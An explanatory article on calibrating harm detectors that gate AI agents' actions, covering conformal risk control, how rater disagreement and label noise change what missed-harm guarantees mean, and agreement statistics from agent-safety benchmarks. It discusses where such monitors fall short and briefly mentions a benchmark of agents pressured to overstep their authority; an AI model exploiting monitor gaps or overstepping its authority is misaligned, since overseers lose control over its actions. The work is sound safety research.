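# Calibrating harm detectors when people disagree about what counts as harm

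## Harm detectors, labels and risk guarantees

A harm detector is a model that scores how harmful an AI system's output, or an AI agent's proposed action, is likely to be. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the detector blocks the action or passes it to a person, and if the score is below the threshold, the action goes ahead. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a folder of old documents, and the agent proposes to permanently delete one of the files. Some people would call that harmful, because the user cannot get the file back and never asked to lose it. Others would say that tidying a folder means throwing out old files. Both readings are reasonable, but the detector has only one threshold, and the deletion's score must fall above or below it.

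Developers often give a numerical guarantee for such a detector, for example that at most 1% of the agent's actions will be both harmful and let through. The guarantee is based on examples that people have labelled as harmful or harmless, and those people disagree about cases like the deleted file.

Feng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *CORA*, built a detector of this kind for agents that operate a phone. The agent proposes one step at a time, such as a tap, a swipe or typed text. Before the phone carries out the step, a separate model scores it between 0 and 1, given the user's goal, the current screen and the recent history. Low-scoring steps run automatically. For the others, a second model recommends that the agent abort, reconsider, or ask the user to confirm. Asking the user is a form of escalation, which means passing a case to a person instead of deciding it automatically.

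A detector errs when it lets a harmful action through (a missed harm) or stops a harmless one (a false alarm). Moving the threshold reduces one error but increases the other, and a detector that blocks everything misses no harm. A poor detector can still have high rates of both. On 150 harmful phone tasks, Feng and colleagues found that hand-written rules had a harm rate of 24.4% and an over-intervention rate, their measure of false alarms, of 46.2%. Their own detector had rates of 4.4% and 19.2% on the same tasks, and its over-intervention rate was 0.4% on 150 matched harmless tasks.

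### From several ratings to one label

To choose a threshold, developers need examples with known answers. They collect proposed actions, show each one to several raters (people who label an example as harmful or not), and usually keep only the majority label. If two of three raters call the deletion harmless and one calls it harmful, the majority label is "harmless", and the deletion can no longer be distinguished from an action that all three raters called harmless.

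A standard of harm is the rule that turns ratings into a label, and a vote is one such rule. A stricter rule would count an action as harmful if any rater objects, and another would have an expert decide by applying a written policy. The vote and the single-objection rule give the same label when raters are unanimous, but they can differ on disputed cases, the examples on which competent raters disagree.

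Labels also depend on what raters can see. In Feng and colleagues' phone benchmark, raters labelled each step from the goal, the screen and the proposed action, without seeing what happened afterwards. The label therefore relies only on information a detector could have had at the time, but a step that looked fine and ended badly counts as harmless.

### Two things called calibration

In its older sense, calibration is a property of scores. If a well-calibrated model gives some examples a 20% probability of a positive label, about 20% of them turn out positive (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*). For a harm detector, about 30% of the actions scored 0.3 should be labelled "harmful". If the raw scores are poorly calibrated, developers can correct them after training, using held-out labelled examples. One way is to sort the scores into bins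 and replace each score with the share of harmful labels in its bin. Another, isotonic regression, fits a curve that never decreases as the raw score rises.

Calibrated scores do not necessarily separate harmful actions from harmless ones. If 5% of all actions are harmful, a detector that scores every action 0.05 is perfectly calibrated, but it gives a permanent deletion the same score as a change of font.

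The other sense of calibration is choosing a threshold so that an error rate stays under a limit. The scores don't have to be probabilities, because only their ranking of the actions matters. A bad ranking makes the result useless, but the guarantee still holds, as *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) points out for a closely related method. For example, if 5% of actions are harmful and a detector's scores are random noise, it would have to stop four in every five actions to keep the harmful ones it misses to 1% of all actions.

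So a detector can have well-calibrated scores without a guaranteed error rate, and its error rate can be guaranteed even if its scores can't be read as probabilities. The terminology can cause confusion because practitioners call the held-back examples a calibration set whether they use them to calibrate scores or to guarantee an error rate.

### Conformal risk control

Feng and colleagues take their threshold rule from *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022). *Conformal Risk Control* generalises conformal prediction, which turns a model's single guess into a set of answers containing the right one with a chosen probability. The generalised method limits the expected value of other kinds of error, provided that the error can only shrink as the system becomes more cautious.

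For a harm detector the ingredients are few. Write s for an action's score, y for its label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and τ for the threshold, so that actions with s ≤ τ go through. The loss for calibration action number i is

L_i(τ) = 1 if s_i ≤ τ and y_i = 1, and 0 otherwise.

This loss is zero for a false alarm. Its average is the missed-harm rate, which is the share of all proposed actions that are labeled "harmful" and that the detector lets through.

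Feng and colleagues' loss averages over every proposed action, including those the detector stops. A limit of 0.01 therefore doesn't ensure that at most 1% of *autonomous* actions are harmful, which is how they describe it. If the detector lets half of the proposals through, 1% of proposals can be 2% of the actions the agent takes. The missed-harm rate is likewise a share of all proposals, not of the harmful ones. If 2% of proposals are harmful, a missed-harm rate of 1% means that the detector let half of the harmful ones through. If fewer than 1% are harmful, a detector that blocks nothing meets the limit.

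The method depends on the loss being monotone, meaning that it never falls as τ rises. This loss is monotone because a higher τ lets more actions through, so each L_i either stays the same or goes from 0 to 1. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that without monotonicity, the same rule can produce an expected loss close to the maximum. The share of *executed* actions that are harmful is not monotone, because raising τ may let through many harmless actions and lower the share. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the method to such quantities, but the limit is looser when the risk is sensitive to the removal of a single calibration example.

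With n calibration actions and a limit α, the rule is to take the most permissive τ for which

(L_1(τ) + … + L_n(τ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α.

Suppose n is 999 and α is 0.01. The denominator is then 1,000, so the numerator can be at most 10. Because the numerator includes an extra 1, at most 9 of the 999 calibration actions can be both labelled harmful and let through. In practice, a developer sorts the actions labelled harmful by score, lowest first, and raises the threshold until just before it would let the tenth through. If the tenth has a score of 0.22, the threshold is set just below 0.22. The scores of the harmless actions don't affect the threshold, but they determine how many false alarms it produces.

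The extra 1 stands for the new action. Its label is unknown, so the rule counts it as a missed harm to be safe. This makes no difference with 999 examples, since 1% of 999 also allows 9 misses, but it matters a lot when there are few. Even a threshold that misses nothing gives 1/(n + 1), which is above 1% when there are fewer than 99 labelled actions. No threshold can then satisfy a 1% limit, so the detector has to stop every action.

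The proof starts with the loosest threshold that misses at most 10 harms among all 1,000 actions, the 999 calibration actions plus the new one. If the new action is no different in kind from the rest, it is equally likely to be any one of the 1,000, so its chance of being a missed harm at this threshold is at most 10 in 1,000. The developer can't compute this threshold without the new action's label, so they use one that misses at most 9 harms among the 999. That threshold misses at most 10 among the 1,000 whatever the new label is, so it is never looser than the first. By monotonicity, a threshold that is no looser misses no more harms, so the developer's chance of missing a harm on the new action is also at most 10 in 1,000.

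The precise form of "no different in kind" is exchangeability, which means that the calibration actions and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. Drawing all of them at random from one large log is enough. This condition is weaker than independence and places no requirements on the detector, which can be crude. But future actions must resemble the calibration set, and on a phone many things can prevent that. Feng and colleagues list changes of app, operating system, device, screen layout and language, and they reweight the calibration examples when the mix of apps shifts. Successive steps of one task also resemble each other more than steps from different tasks, so they split their data in blocks to reduce the dependence.

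The rule can be more cautious than necessary. With 150 labelled actions and a 1% limit, it permits no missed harm in the calibration set, and the expected missed-harm rate is about 0.66%, which leaves a third of the allowance unused. Bai and Ramdas (2026), in *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure*, note that the rule typically leaves some allowance unused, and give a procedure that uses the remainder without breaking the guarantee. In an image-classification test with 50 calibration examples and a 15% limit, their procedure raised the average error from 14.21% to 14.95% and reduced the average number of candidate labels per set from 10.77 to 8.92.

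### On average, or for the calibration set in hand

Conformal risk control bounds the error rate averaged over calibration sets as well as new actions. A developer who repeated the calibration with 999 fresh examples would get a different threshold and a different true error rate. Angelopoulos and Bates explain, for conformal prediction, that the limit holds for the average over many such repetitions, while any one calibration set gives a rate somewhat above or below it.

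In the worked example, if no two actions share a score and harmful actions are common enough for the limit to bind, the true missed-harm rate across calibration sets follows a Beta distribution with a mean of 1% and a standard deviation of about 0.3 percentage points. About 46% of calibration sets produce a detector whose true rate is above 1%. Most of the overshoots are small, and about 90% of sets give a rate between roughly 0.5% and 1.6%. Still, a developer who follows the rule and then claims that this detector misses at most 1% has only about a 54% chance of being right.

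A stricter kind of bound applies to the particular calibration set the developer has. In *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021) let the user choose a second number, δ, and guarantee that with probability at least 1 − δ the calibration set yields a threshold whose true error rate is within the limit. They compute an upper confidence bound on the true error at each threshold, and loosen the threshold only as long as that bound stays below α. For a loss that is always 0 or 1, they recommend the exact binomial calculation. With 999 examples, a 1% limit and 95% confidence, the developer may allow 4 missed harms in the calibration set, where the average bound allowed 9. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing 4 or fewer missed harms would be about 3%, which is under 5%, while the chance of seeing 5 or fewer would be about 7%. The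 smallest workable calibration set also grows, from 99 examples to 299.

Bates and colleagues also make a stronger assumption than exchangeability. They require independent draws from one distribution, because the observed error has to approach the true error as the calibration set grows.

*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies both kinds of bound to a detector of errors in medical summaries written by a language model. For invented statements, it limits, on average, the chance that a document contains an unflagged one. For omissions, it limits the expected fraction that goes unflagged, with 95% confidence. Both limits are 15%. Across five datasets, the rates on held-out documents were 5.7% to 12.8% for invented statements and 2.0% to 10.4% for omissions. Bedi and colleagues attribute the low omission rates to the stricter guarantee. This seems right but incomplete, since the two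 losses measure different things and the rates are not directly comparable. The caution also adds reading time. On the three datasets with the longest documents, the omission detector sent clinicians back to between 62% and 72% of the source sentences.

Both calculations take the label y as given, so they are equally valid whatever its source. In the medical case the calibration labels came from an LLM judge, a language model that labels in place of a person, and Bedi and colleagues state their guarantees with respect to those labels. A hospital that prefers its own clinicians' view of what counts as an error can use their labels and run the same procedure. The deleted file enters the calibration set with y = 0 if the two-to-one vote decides its label, and letting it through then doesn't count as a miss. If any objection is enough to count as harm, the file enters with y = 1, and letting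 it through uses up one of the nine permitted misses.

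## What a risk guarantee promises when raters disagree

A bound on the missed-harm rate holds only for the labels that new actions would get from the same rating process as the calibration data, with the developer recruiting raters in the same way, showing them the same screen and combining their answers by the same rule. The proof of conformal risk control treats a new action as one more labelled example, although nobody will collect its label because the agent doesn't wait for a panel.

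Changing any part of the labeling process, such as the written policy or the number of raters, changes what the bound means, even if the detector and the actions stay the same. How the developer assigns raters to actions also matters. If each action gets a fresh panel, the bound applies to the pool of raters from which the panels are drawn. If the same three employees label the whole calibration set, the bound applies to those three, and the calculation doesn't show whether their colleagues would agree with them.

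Suppose a developer calibrates to standard A, and a user cares about standard B. For any detector,

missed-harm rate under B = missed-harm rate under A + (share let through that only B labels harmful) − (share let through that only A labels harmful).

Calibration limits the rate under A. The two shares in brackets depend on how A and B disagree, and the calibration set contains no information about them unless someone has labelled it under both standards.

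### Who labelled the harm in CORA

The phone-agent detector's threshold depends on labels, but it can be hard to find out how such labels were made. Feng and colleagues tested the detector on Phone-Harm, a benchmark of tasks that people wrote and labelled. They define a step as harmful if it would go against the user's goal or materially advance an unsafe outcome, such as an unintended disclosure. They set aside a subset for checking an LLM judge, and where independent raters of that subset disagreed, they settled the label by adjudication under a written manual. They don't report how often raters disagreed. They rely on the judge for their main evaluation and describe its agreement with the adjudicated labels as high, but don't give a figure.

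The judge's instructions set their own standard of harm. In tasks that test for blunders by the agent, the judge must treat the final confirmation of an irreversible deletion as harmful in itself. The deleted file from the tidying example would therefore count as harm, even if most people thought the user's request covered it. But to avoid blocking too much, the judge must also answer "no" when the evidence is insufficient, so it probably labels many other disputed cases harmless. The judge also reads the agent's written reasoning, which isn't listed among the evidence for the human raters.

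Feng and colleagues set the threshold using recordings of agents at work rather than the benchmark. The mathematical guarantee applies to the labels on these recordings, but they do not name the people or models that assigned them. They kept the benchmark independent of the calibration data to see how the detector handles unfamiliar harms. That is a sensible test, but it means the guarantee does not extend to the harm rates measured on the benchmark.

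The detector's harm rate of 4.4% on the harmful tasks is, like the limit, a share of all proposed steps. The published rate among executed steps alone is 5.3%. By definition, the rate among executed steps can't be lower than the rate among all proposed steps. The published figures show it as lower for three of the eight systems in the comparison, so at least some of them must come from a different calculation.

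The limit also covers only the steps that the detector lets through by itself. In one experiment with a 5% limit, the calibrated threshold let through harmful steps at a rate of 2.4%. When a second model reviewed the rejected steps, the rate at the same threshold rose to 5.7%. The share of steps executed also rose, from 90.0% to 93.3%, so the second model presumably released some of the steps the detector had rejected.

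### One detector, several missed-harm rates

How much the standard of harm matters depends on how many actions are disputed and what the detector does with them. Suppose a large pool of raters would unanimously call 80% of proposed actions harmless and 5% harmful. The remaining 15% are disputed, and 40% of the pool would call each of them harmful (a rater share q of 0.4). The detector lets through all the harmless actions, all the disputed ones and a tenth of the clearly harmful ones.

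A fresh panel rates each action. Clearly harmful actions add 5% × 0.1 = 0.5% to the missed-harm rate under every standard. Disputed actions add 15% × p, where p is the chance that a disputed action counts as harmful under a given standard and is the only quantity that differs between standards.

| Standard of harm | Chance p that a disputed action is labelled harmful | Missed-harm rate |
|---|---|---|
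| Majority of the whole pool | 0, because 40% is less than half | 0.5% + 0% = 0.5% |
| Majority of five raters | 10 × 0.4³ × 0.6² + 5 × 0.4⁴ × 0.6 + 0.4⁵ = 0.317 | 0.5% + 4.8% = 5.3% |
| Majority of three raters | 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352 | 0.5% + 5.3% = 5.8% |
| One rater drawn at random | 0.4 | 0.5% + 6.0% = 6.5% |
| Any objection among five raters | 1 − 0.6⁵ = 0.922 | 0.5% + 13.8% = 14.3% |

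A panel of three labels an action harmful if at least two raters vote that way. Exactly two harmful votes can occur in three ways, each with probability 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6, and three harmful votes can occur in one way. The calculation for five raters is the same but with more combinations. Under the single-objection rule, an action avoids the harmful label only if all five raters call it harmless, which happens with probability 0.6⁵, or about 8%.

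The missed-harm rate ranges from 0.5% to 14.3% across the five standards, although the detector makes the same decisions under each. A developer with a 1% limit could truthfully report that the detector meets it if the majority view of the whole pool sets the label. The detector exceeds the limit by a wide margin under the other four standards.

Panel size is also part of the standard. The missed-harm rate is 6.5% with a single rater. Under majority vote, it is 5.8% with three raters, 5.3% with five and about 2.8% with 25. It falls towards 0.5% as panels grow because larger panels match the pool's majority more reliably. Under the single-objection rule, larger panels raise the rate instead, from 12.3% with three raters to 14.3% with five. A majority vote exaggerates whichever side is larger, so it can also be stricter than a single rater. If q were 0.6 on the disputed actions, the pool's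 majority would label all of them harmful and the missed-harm rate would be 15.5%, against 9.5% for a random rater.

The standard also changes how often the detector interrupts the agent. Suppose the scores rank harmless actions lowest, disputed ones next and clearly harmful ones highest, and the developer allows exactly 1% of all actions to be both harmful and let through. If the pool's majority defines harm, the detector can let through every disputed action and a fifth of the clearly harmful ones, so it stops 4% of all actions. If a random rater's label defines harm, it has to stop every clearly harmful action and most of the disputed ones. The disputed actions it lets through can make up only 2.5% of all actions, because a random rater would call 40% of them harmful, and 2.5% × 0.4 = 1%. It therefore stops the other disputed actions (12.5% of all actions) and the clearly harmful ones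 (5%), or 17.5% in total.

An average q of 0.4 can also come from a divided pool. Suppose a fifth of the raters have a q of 0.8 on the disputed actions and the rest have a q of 0.3. The average is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.4, so every rate in the table stays the same. But the missed-harm rate is 0.5% + 15% × 0.8 = 12.5% for a random member of the smaller group and 0.5% + 15% × 0.3 = 5.0% for a random member of the larger group. If a developer hires one person to label everything, the guarantee applies to that person's judgments, which may resemble those of either group.

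### Calibrating to the spread of ratings

Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023) studied this problem in medicine in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, where a model returns a set of possible diagnoses that should contain the right one with a chosen probability. They distinguish two label distributions. The voted distribution puts all its probability on the diagnosis with the most support. The aggregated distribution spreads probability according to the experts' opinions, and is the same as the soft label when each expert names a single diagnosis. Calibrating on voted labels gives a guarantee about the diagnosis that wins the vote, so a diagnosis that loses with 40% of the experts' support is ignored, just as the disputed actions are under the pool's majority.

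Their main data came from dermatology, with 1,949 cases and 419 possible skin conditions. The dermatologists ranked the conditions they thought plausible. A first-ranked condition gets a weight of 1, a second-ranked one gets 1/2, and so on, and tied conditions split their weight. A condition's share is its total weight across the dermatologists divided by the total for all conditions. If one dermatologist lists eczema first and psoriasis second, and another lists only psoriasis, eczema has a weight of 1 and psoriasis 1.5, which gives shares of 40% and 60%.

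Stutz and colleagues calibrated the diagnosis sets on voted labels for 73% coverage (72% in their abstract). On average, the sets contained only about 62% of the aggregated probability. Some left out conditions that experts considered quite plausible, including a melanoma. Calibrating on the aggregated distribution raised average coverage to the target, but the average set grew from 2.66 conditions to 4.57. Most of the missing coverage had been in cases where the dermatologists disagreed, and a model can cover those only by listing more conditions.

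Their method, Monte Carlo conformal prediction, replaces each case's shares with labels drawn at random:

1. Turn the opinions on each of the n calibration cases into shares, such as 60% psoriasis and 40% eczema.
2. Draw m labels for each case according to its shares. With m = 10, this case gets about six copies labelled psoriasis and four labelled eczema.
3. Record the probability that the classifier gives to each drawn label, and pool all m × n values.
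4. Sort the values from lowest to highest and take the one in position ⌊αm(n + 1)⌋ − m + 1 as the threshold, where α is the permitted error and the half-brackets mean rounding down.
5. For a new case, return every condition to which the classifier gives at least the threshold probability.

With m = 1 this is ordinary conformal prediction on randomly drawn labels, and the full guarantee of 1 − α applies. But one unlucky draw can shift the threshold, especially if there are few calibration cases. Drawing more labels per case makes the result steadier but breaks the usual proof's assumption of exchangeability, because ten copies of one patient are not exchangeable with a new patient.

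Stutz and colleagues therefore use p-values. For one round of draws, the p-value of the new case measures how low its classifier probability ranks among the calibration cases, and the chance that it is α or less is at most α. Averaging the m p-values weakens this property. Suppose that one p-value is u, a random number between 0 and 1, and the other is always 1 − u. Each is valid alone, but their average is always 0.5, so it is at or below 0.5 with probability 1, twice the permitted 0.5. A classical result shows that the chance of the average being α or less is never more than 2α, so the general guarantee is 1 − 2α, or 80% for a 90% target.

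In their experiments, average coverage was still close to 1 − α. For users who need a proof, they offer a second version that holds back part of the calibration data to estimate how the averaged p-values are distributed. This version guarantees coverage of (1 − α)(1 − δ), where δ is a small chance that the estimate is off, provided the held-back cases are independent.

The factor of two can be avoided here, because conformal risk control gives the full 1 − α for the same threshold. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2025), in *E-Values Expand the Scope of Conformal Prediction*, call the factor theoretically unavoidable and describe the better results in practice as an open problem. It is unavoidable for arbitrary p-values, but the p-values here are not arbitrary. To apply conformal risk control, the loss for a case is defined as the share of its m drawn labels that the set leaves out. This loss lies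 between 0 and 1 and never rises as the sets grow. Whole patients, each with all ten labels, are exchangeable even though the separate copies are not.

The threshold satisfies the rule. With 999 cases, ten draws each and α = 10%, it is the 991st value from the bottom, so at most 990 drawn labels fall below it, for a total loss of at most 99 cases. Adding 1 for the new patient and dividing by 1,000 gives 10%. The expected loss on the new patient is therefore at most 10%, where the loss is the chance that a label drawn from the patient's shares falls outside the set.

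The same reasoning works for a harm detector, which doesn't need the random draws. The loss for an action that goes through can be the share of its raters who called it harmful. With 999 calibration actions and a 1% limit, these shares may add up to at most 9. The deleted file, which one of three raters called harmful, adds one third to that total. The guarantee then bounds the missed-harm rate for a random rater, which was 6.5% in the worked example.

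#### E-values and credal regions

Gauthier and colleagues avoid the factor of two by replacing p-values with e-values. An e-value is a non-negative random quantity whose expected value is at most 1, so the chance that it reaches 1/α is at most α. To compute one, they score how badly a label fits each case, then divide the new case's score by the average score of all the cases, including the new one. An average of e-values is also an e-value, even if they depend on each other, so the guarantee stays at 1 − α.

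E-values produce larger sets. With a coverage target of 70%, the e-value sets covered about 90% and the p-value sets about 70% on 857 ambiguous photographs, each with at least two labels that had 10% or more of the votes. Halving α, so that the weaker theorem also guarantees 70%, raised the p-value sets' coverage only to about 85%, according to Gauthier and colleagues. E-values have little to offer for this problem because the conformal risk control argument already gives Monte Carlo conformal prediction its full guarantee, but they do allow things that p-values don't, such as choosing the error level after seeing the data.

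Another approach is to predict the disagreement. In *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth*, Caprio, Stutz and colleagues (2024) construct a credal region, a convex set of label distributions that contains the experts' distribution with probability at least 1 − α. From this region they derive a set of labels with coverage of at least (1 − α)(1 − δ), where δ is the maximum probability that any distribution in the region may assign to labels outside the set. In most of their tests, these label sets were smaller than those an earlier method derived from the same regions.

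For a harm detector, a credal region is a range for the rater share q. This range is less informative about a disputed action than a developer might expect. Caprio and colleagues score a candidate distribution by averaging the classifier's probabilities, using the candidate's probabilities as weights. Suppose the classifier gives "harmful" a probability of 0.3 and the calibrated threshold is 0.4. A candidate share q then scores 0.3q + 0.7(1 − q), which is at least 0.4 when q is at most 0.75. The region therefore runs from 0 to 0.75, which includes the possibility that nobody would object.

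This always happens because such an average is highest when all the weight is on the label the classifier scores highest. Any non-empty region therefore includes unanimous agreement on that label, so the region can never show that raters will disagree. In two dermatology examples, Caprio and colleagues found that the region included unanimity on "medium risk" and attributed all of the uncertainty to a lack of knowledge that more data might remedy. With this score, they would have reached the same conclusion for any case, however much the dermatologists disagreed.

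### Is a guarantee relative to the raters the best available?

Stutz and colleagues concede that their guarantee applies to the experts' aggregated opinions, not the patient's actual condition. They call this "the best one can hope for" when nobody observes the true labels.

Given that premise, they are right that the ratings alone can't support a guarantee about the truth. Two clinics could have identical photographs and ratings even if the dermatologists in one are always right about melanoma and those in the other miss one case in ten. Because the calibration sets are the same, statistics on the ratings can't distinguish the clinics, and any procedure will choose the same threshold for both. In a simulation, Stutz and colleagues recovered 95% coverage of the true labels, but only because they drew the calibration labels from the true probabilities.

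The premise doesn't always hold. A clinic could biopsy a random sample of patients and calibrate on the results. The sample has to be random because doctors normally biopsy the lesions that worry them, and those aren't exchangeable with the rest. At a 10% limit, the method works with as few as nine cases, although the sets would be very large. For phone agents, the files that users restore and the payments they dispute are a rough equivalent of biopsy results, but they cover only harm that someone noticed from actions the agent carried out.

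Even with ratings alone, a developer can get a guarantee that covers more than one standard. When a panel of five rates an action, the single-objection label is harmful whenever the majority label is. A threshold that keeps the single-objection rate under 1% therefore also keeps the rate under 1% for the panel's majority and for a rater picked at random from the panel. In the worked example, with the same ranking of scores as before, this would mean stopping 18.9% of all actions instead of 17.5%. The increase is small here because the random-rater standard already requires stopping most of the disputed actions.

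The phrase "best one can hope for" is also a little misleading for harm, which differs from diagnosis. When two dermatologists disagree about a rash, they disagree about a fact that a good enough test could settle, but two people can know everything about the deleted file, including that the user never missed it, and still disagree about whether deleting it was harmful. Caprio and colleagues describe a similar split among statisticians. Some hold that a true distribution exists and ask whether the region contains it. Others, following Bruno de Finetti, regard probabilities as expressions of somebody's judgement, so they see no true distribution for the region to contain. If harm is also a matter of judgement, a guarantee relative to raters isn't second best to a guarantee about true harm, because there is no true harm to measure. But then the developer needs a reason for using these raters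 and not others, since they no longer stand in for a hidden fact.

### Random noise and systematic disagreement

Purely random errors in the calibration labels can make a guarantee safer. Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas (2026), in *IntroConformal*, calibrated a filter that removes false claims from a model's descriptions of images. They then flipped a random 5%, 10% or 15% of the calibration labels, recalibrated, and measured the error on test images against the original labels, which came from an LLM judge. The table shows averages over 20 rounds of flips at each noise level. A response counts as withheld if the filter removed every claim in it.

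| Labels flipped | Threshold | Rate of false claims on test images | Responses withheld entirely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.940 | 5.4% | 25.0% |
| 5% | 0.956 | 1.2% | 53.5% |
| 10% | 0.961 | 0.1% | 67.8% |
| 15% | 0.964 | under 0.1% | 77.1% |

The filter became safer and much less useful. Most of the claims that pass a good filter are true, so random label flips make far more true claims look like errors than errors look like true claims. The calibration data then appear to contain more errors than they do, and the procedure sets a stricter threshold.

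The effect on a harm detector could be drastic, since its limits tend to be lower. Suppose that 1% of the actions let through are harmful and that 5% of the labels are flipped at random. The apparent share of harmful actions is then 0.99 × 5% + 0.01 × 95%, or 5.9%. To keep the missed-harm rate measured with such labels at 1% of all proposals, the detector could let through at most about a fifth of proposals, even if none of those were harmful. The single-objection rule is especially sensitive to rater errors. If each rater wrongly objects to 2% of harmless actions, at least one of five will object to 9.6% of them, and the detector would have to stop roughly nine actions in ten to meet a 1% limit.

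Some disagreement behaves like this noise. In the worked example, small panels sometimes label a disputed action harmful when most of the pool would not. With panels of three, this raises the measured rate from 0.5% to 5.8%. The resulting threshold is more cautious than one based on the pool's majority.

Systematic disagreement lacks this built-in safety and can make the threshold too loose. Suppose raters overlook half of the harmful actions, regardless of the detector's score, and never label a harmless one harmful. An apparent missed-harm rate of 1% is then a real rate of 2%. The result is worse if the detector also gives the overlooked actions low scores, which is likely if it learned from the same raters. Raters biased in the other direction would make the threshold too strict. Atabuzzaman and colleagues acknowledge that biased labels could produce a permissive threshold, but they tested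 only random label flips.

For the one-fifth of the pool whose q is 0.8, the majority label is biased in this sense. The majority label is "harmless" for every disputed action, but a typical member of this group objects to four in five of them. The developer measures a missed-harm rate of 0.5%, but the rate for this group is 12.5%. Collecting more ratings from the same pool would not help, because a larger panel makes it more certain that the majority will outvote this group.

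## Measuring how much raters disagree and finding out why

A developer needs to know how much the raters disagree and why, because random slips and systematic disagreement affect a threshold differently. Measuring the disagreement is easier than finding its cause, but the most obvious measure is misleading when harm is rare.

### Raw agreement, kappa and alpha

Raw agreement is the share of examples that two raters label the same way. With three or more raters, it is the average over all pairs. Two raters can agree often by chance. If each calls a random 5% of actions harmful, they will give the same label to 0.05² + 0.95² = 90.5% of actions.

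Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e),

where P_o is raw agreement and P_e is the agreement the two raters would reach if each gave out "harmful" at their usual rate without looking at the actions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than luck.

Krippendorff's alpha uses disagreement instead:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e,

where D_o is how often two ratings of the same action differ, and D_e is how often two ratings drawn at random from the whole collection would differ. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings. On an ordered scale, it can also count a near miss as a smaller disagreement than a clash between opposite ends. For two raters who use "harmful" about equally often, kappa and alpha are almost identical on a large sample.

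The table shows three pairs of raters, each labelling 1,000 actions.

| Share of ratings that are "harmful" | Both say harmful | Only one does | Neither does | Raw agreement | Expected by luck | κ and α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 | 100 | 450 | 90.0% | 50.0% | 0.80 |
| 6% | 10 | 100 | 890 | 90.0% | 88.7% | 0.11 |
| 11% | 74 | 72 | 854 | 92.8% | 80.4% | 0.63 |

In the 6% row, the raters agree on 90% of actions, but when one rater calls an action harmful, the other agrees only 10 times in 60. Almost all their agreement comes from the 890 actions that neither called harmful. An agent's ordinary work is also mostly harmless, so high raw agreement on logs of that work is weak evidence that raters agree about harm.

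The 11% row describes the pool from the earlier worked example, where everyone agrees on 85% of actions and 40% of raters object to each of the rest. Two raters from that pool would agree on 93% of actions, with a kappa of 0.63. The detector in that example had a missed-harm rate between 0.5% and 14.3%, depending on the standard of harm, even though a developer might be content with that level of agreement.

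Real data show the same gap between the measures. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) had two reviewers check whether 200 of the AI agents' tool calls carried out the intended action. The reviewers agreed on 97.0% of the calls, but kappa was only .687 because nearly all the calls carried out the intended action.

Kappa and alpha depend on the mix of examples. The same raters would get a higher kappa on a sample that is half harmful than on one where harm is rare, so coefficients from different benchmarks are not directly comparable. Publishing the counts along with the coefficient lets readers judge the level of agreement themselves.

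### How far people agree about agents' actions

*DelegationBench* is mainly about when an agent should act and when it should check with the user first. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files in the Downloads folder, and the agent proposes to delete a thumbnail permanently. In a matching scenario, it only moves the thumbnail to the Trash. Three computer-science students labelled all 156 scenarios, choosing whether the agent should act, ask for permission, request a missing fact, or refuse. For a harm detector, the last three all mean that the action should not proceed immediately.

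The three students gave the same label in 79 scenarios, split two to one in 70, and gave three different labels in 7. Alpha was .437 across the four responses and .543 for "act" against everything else, so they agreed more about whether to stop the agent than about why. Pochampally also compared each student with the other two and found a match of 74–80% on the four responses and 82–90% on act or not. Both ranges overstate agreement because they leave out the scenarios on which the other two students disagreed.

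The published counts are enough to work out how the three students voted on whether the agent should act. All three would let it act in 44 scenarios, two of them in 25, one in 28, and none in 59. The majority therefore lets the agent act in 69 scenarios, and in 25 of those one student objected. A detector that reproduced the majority label perfectly would have a missed-harm rate of zero by the majority's standard, 5.3% by the standard of a student picked at random, and 16.0% if a single objection counts as harm.

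Four other benchmarks from 2026 also measured agreement on what agents do. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) put agents under pressure from a simulated user to overstep their authority, and pairs of students labelled the complete records of 160 runs as safe or unsafe. *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) took moments when a phone agent's next step could do harm and asked two professionals from the internet industry whether the proposed step was safe, unsafe or useless. In *AURA-Eval* (Shang, Androna and colleagues, 2026), each item includes a written note of the risk, and the question is whether the agent's next action avoids it. *LPS-BENCH* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) has separate safety criteria for every case, such as which details of a booking the agent must clarify before it pays.

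| Study | Basis for the label | Raters per item | Items | Raw agreement | Corrected for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pochampally | General definitions of "act" and "ask" | 3 | 156 | 77% | α = .543 |
| Jia and colleagues | Guidelines and a short safety boundary | 2 | 160 | 80.0% | not given |
| Tang and colleagues | A protocol for what needs the user's approval | 2 | 158 | 86.1% | κ = .781 |
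| Shang and colleagues | A named risk | 3 | 84 | 88.9% | α = .759 |
| Chen and colleagues | Criteria written for the case | 2 | 216 | 97.2% | not given |

Raters seem to agree more when their instructions settle more in advance. The evidence is only suggestive, because the tasks and raters differ, and Shang and colleagues deliberately included items on which their LLM judges had disagreed. But the rarity of harm doesn't explain the pattern. In *LPS-BENCH*, the agents' published safety rates imply that about a third of the 216 runs were safe. With that mix, 97.2% raw agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.94. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE*, the LLM judge called about half of all runs unsafe, and if the students did too, their kappa was about 0.6.

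Raters who use criteria written for the specific case mostly check what the agent did. They can agree that it paid before clarifying the date without having a view on whether that was harmful. Their high agreement shows that the criteria are clear, but whoever wrote the criteria made the judgement about harm.

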